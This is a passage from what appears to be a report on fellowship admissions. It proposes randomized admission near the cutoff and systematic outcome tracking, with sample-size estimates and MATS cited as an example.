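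Admitting some candidates near the cutoff at random is sound in theory, but little direct evidence supports it. In Cowgill's experiment, some people whom recruiters would have rejected turned out to be good engineers, though the experiment randomized interviews, not jobs. A fellowship could fill most of its places as usual, then hold a lottery for the rest among applicants whose scores were too close to separate. Comparing the winners with the losers a few years later would show how much the fellowship itself had helped, and comparing winners from listed universities with winners from elsewhere would show whether equal scores meant equal performance. To find out whether its bar is too high, the program would have to include some people it would normally reject.

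One program would learn slowly from this, since detecting even a moderate difference takes about 175 people in each group. If ten programs each reserved 12 places in three rounds, they would have 360 people to compare. Programs with unfilled places would give up little, provided their mentors have time for the extra fellows.

Organizations can't tell whether any of these changes work unless they record outcomes. This recommendation needs less evidence than the others because it is a way to learn what works, and MATS has shown that a fairly small program can do it. With each applicant's consent, an organization should record their university, test scores and interview ratings, and later add what they went on to do, even if it rejected them. Mentors' ratings are a poor final measure because mentors often chose the fellows they rate, so outside researchers should judge some of the finished work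 without knowing who wrote it or where the person studied.
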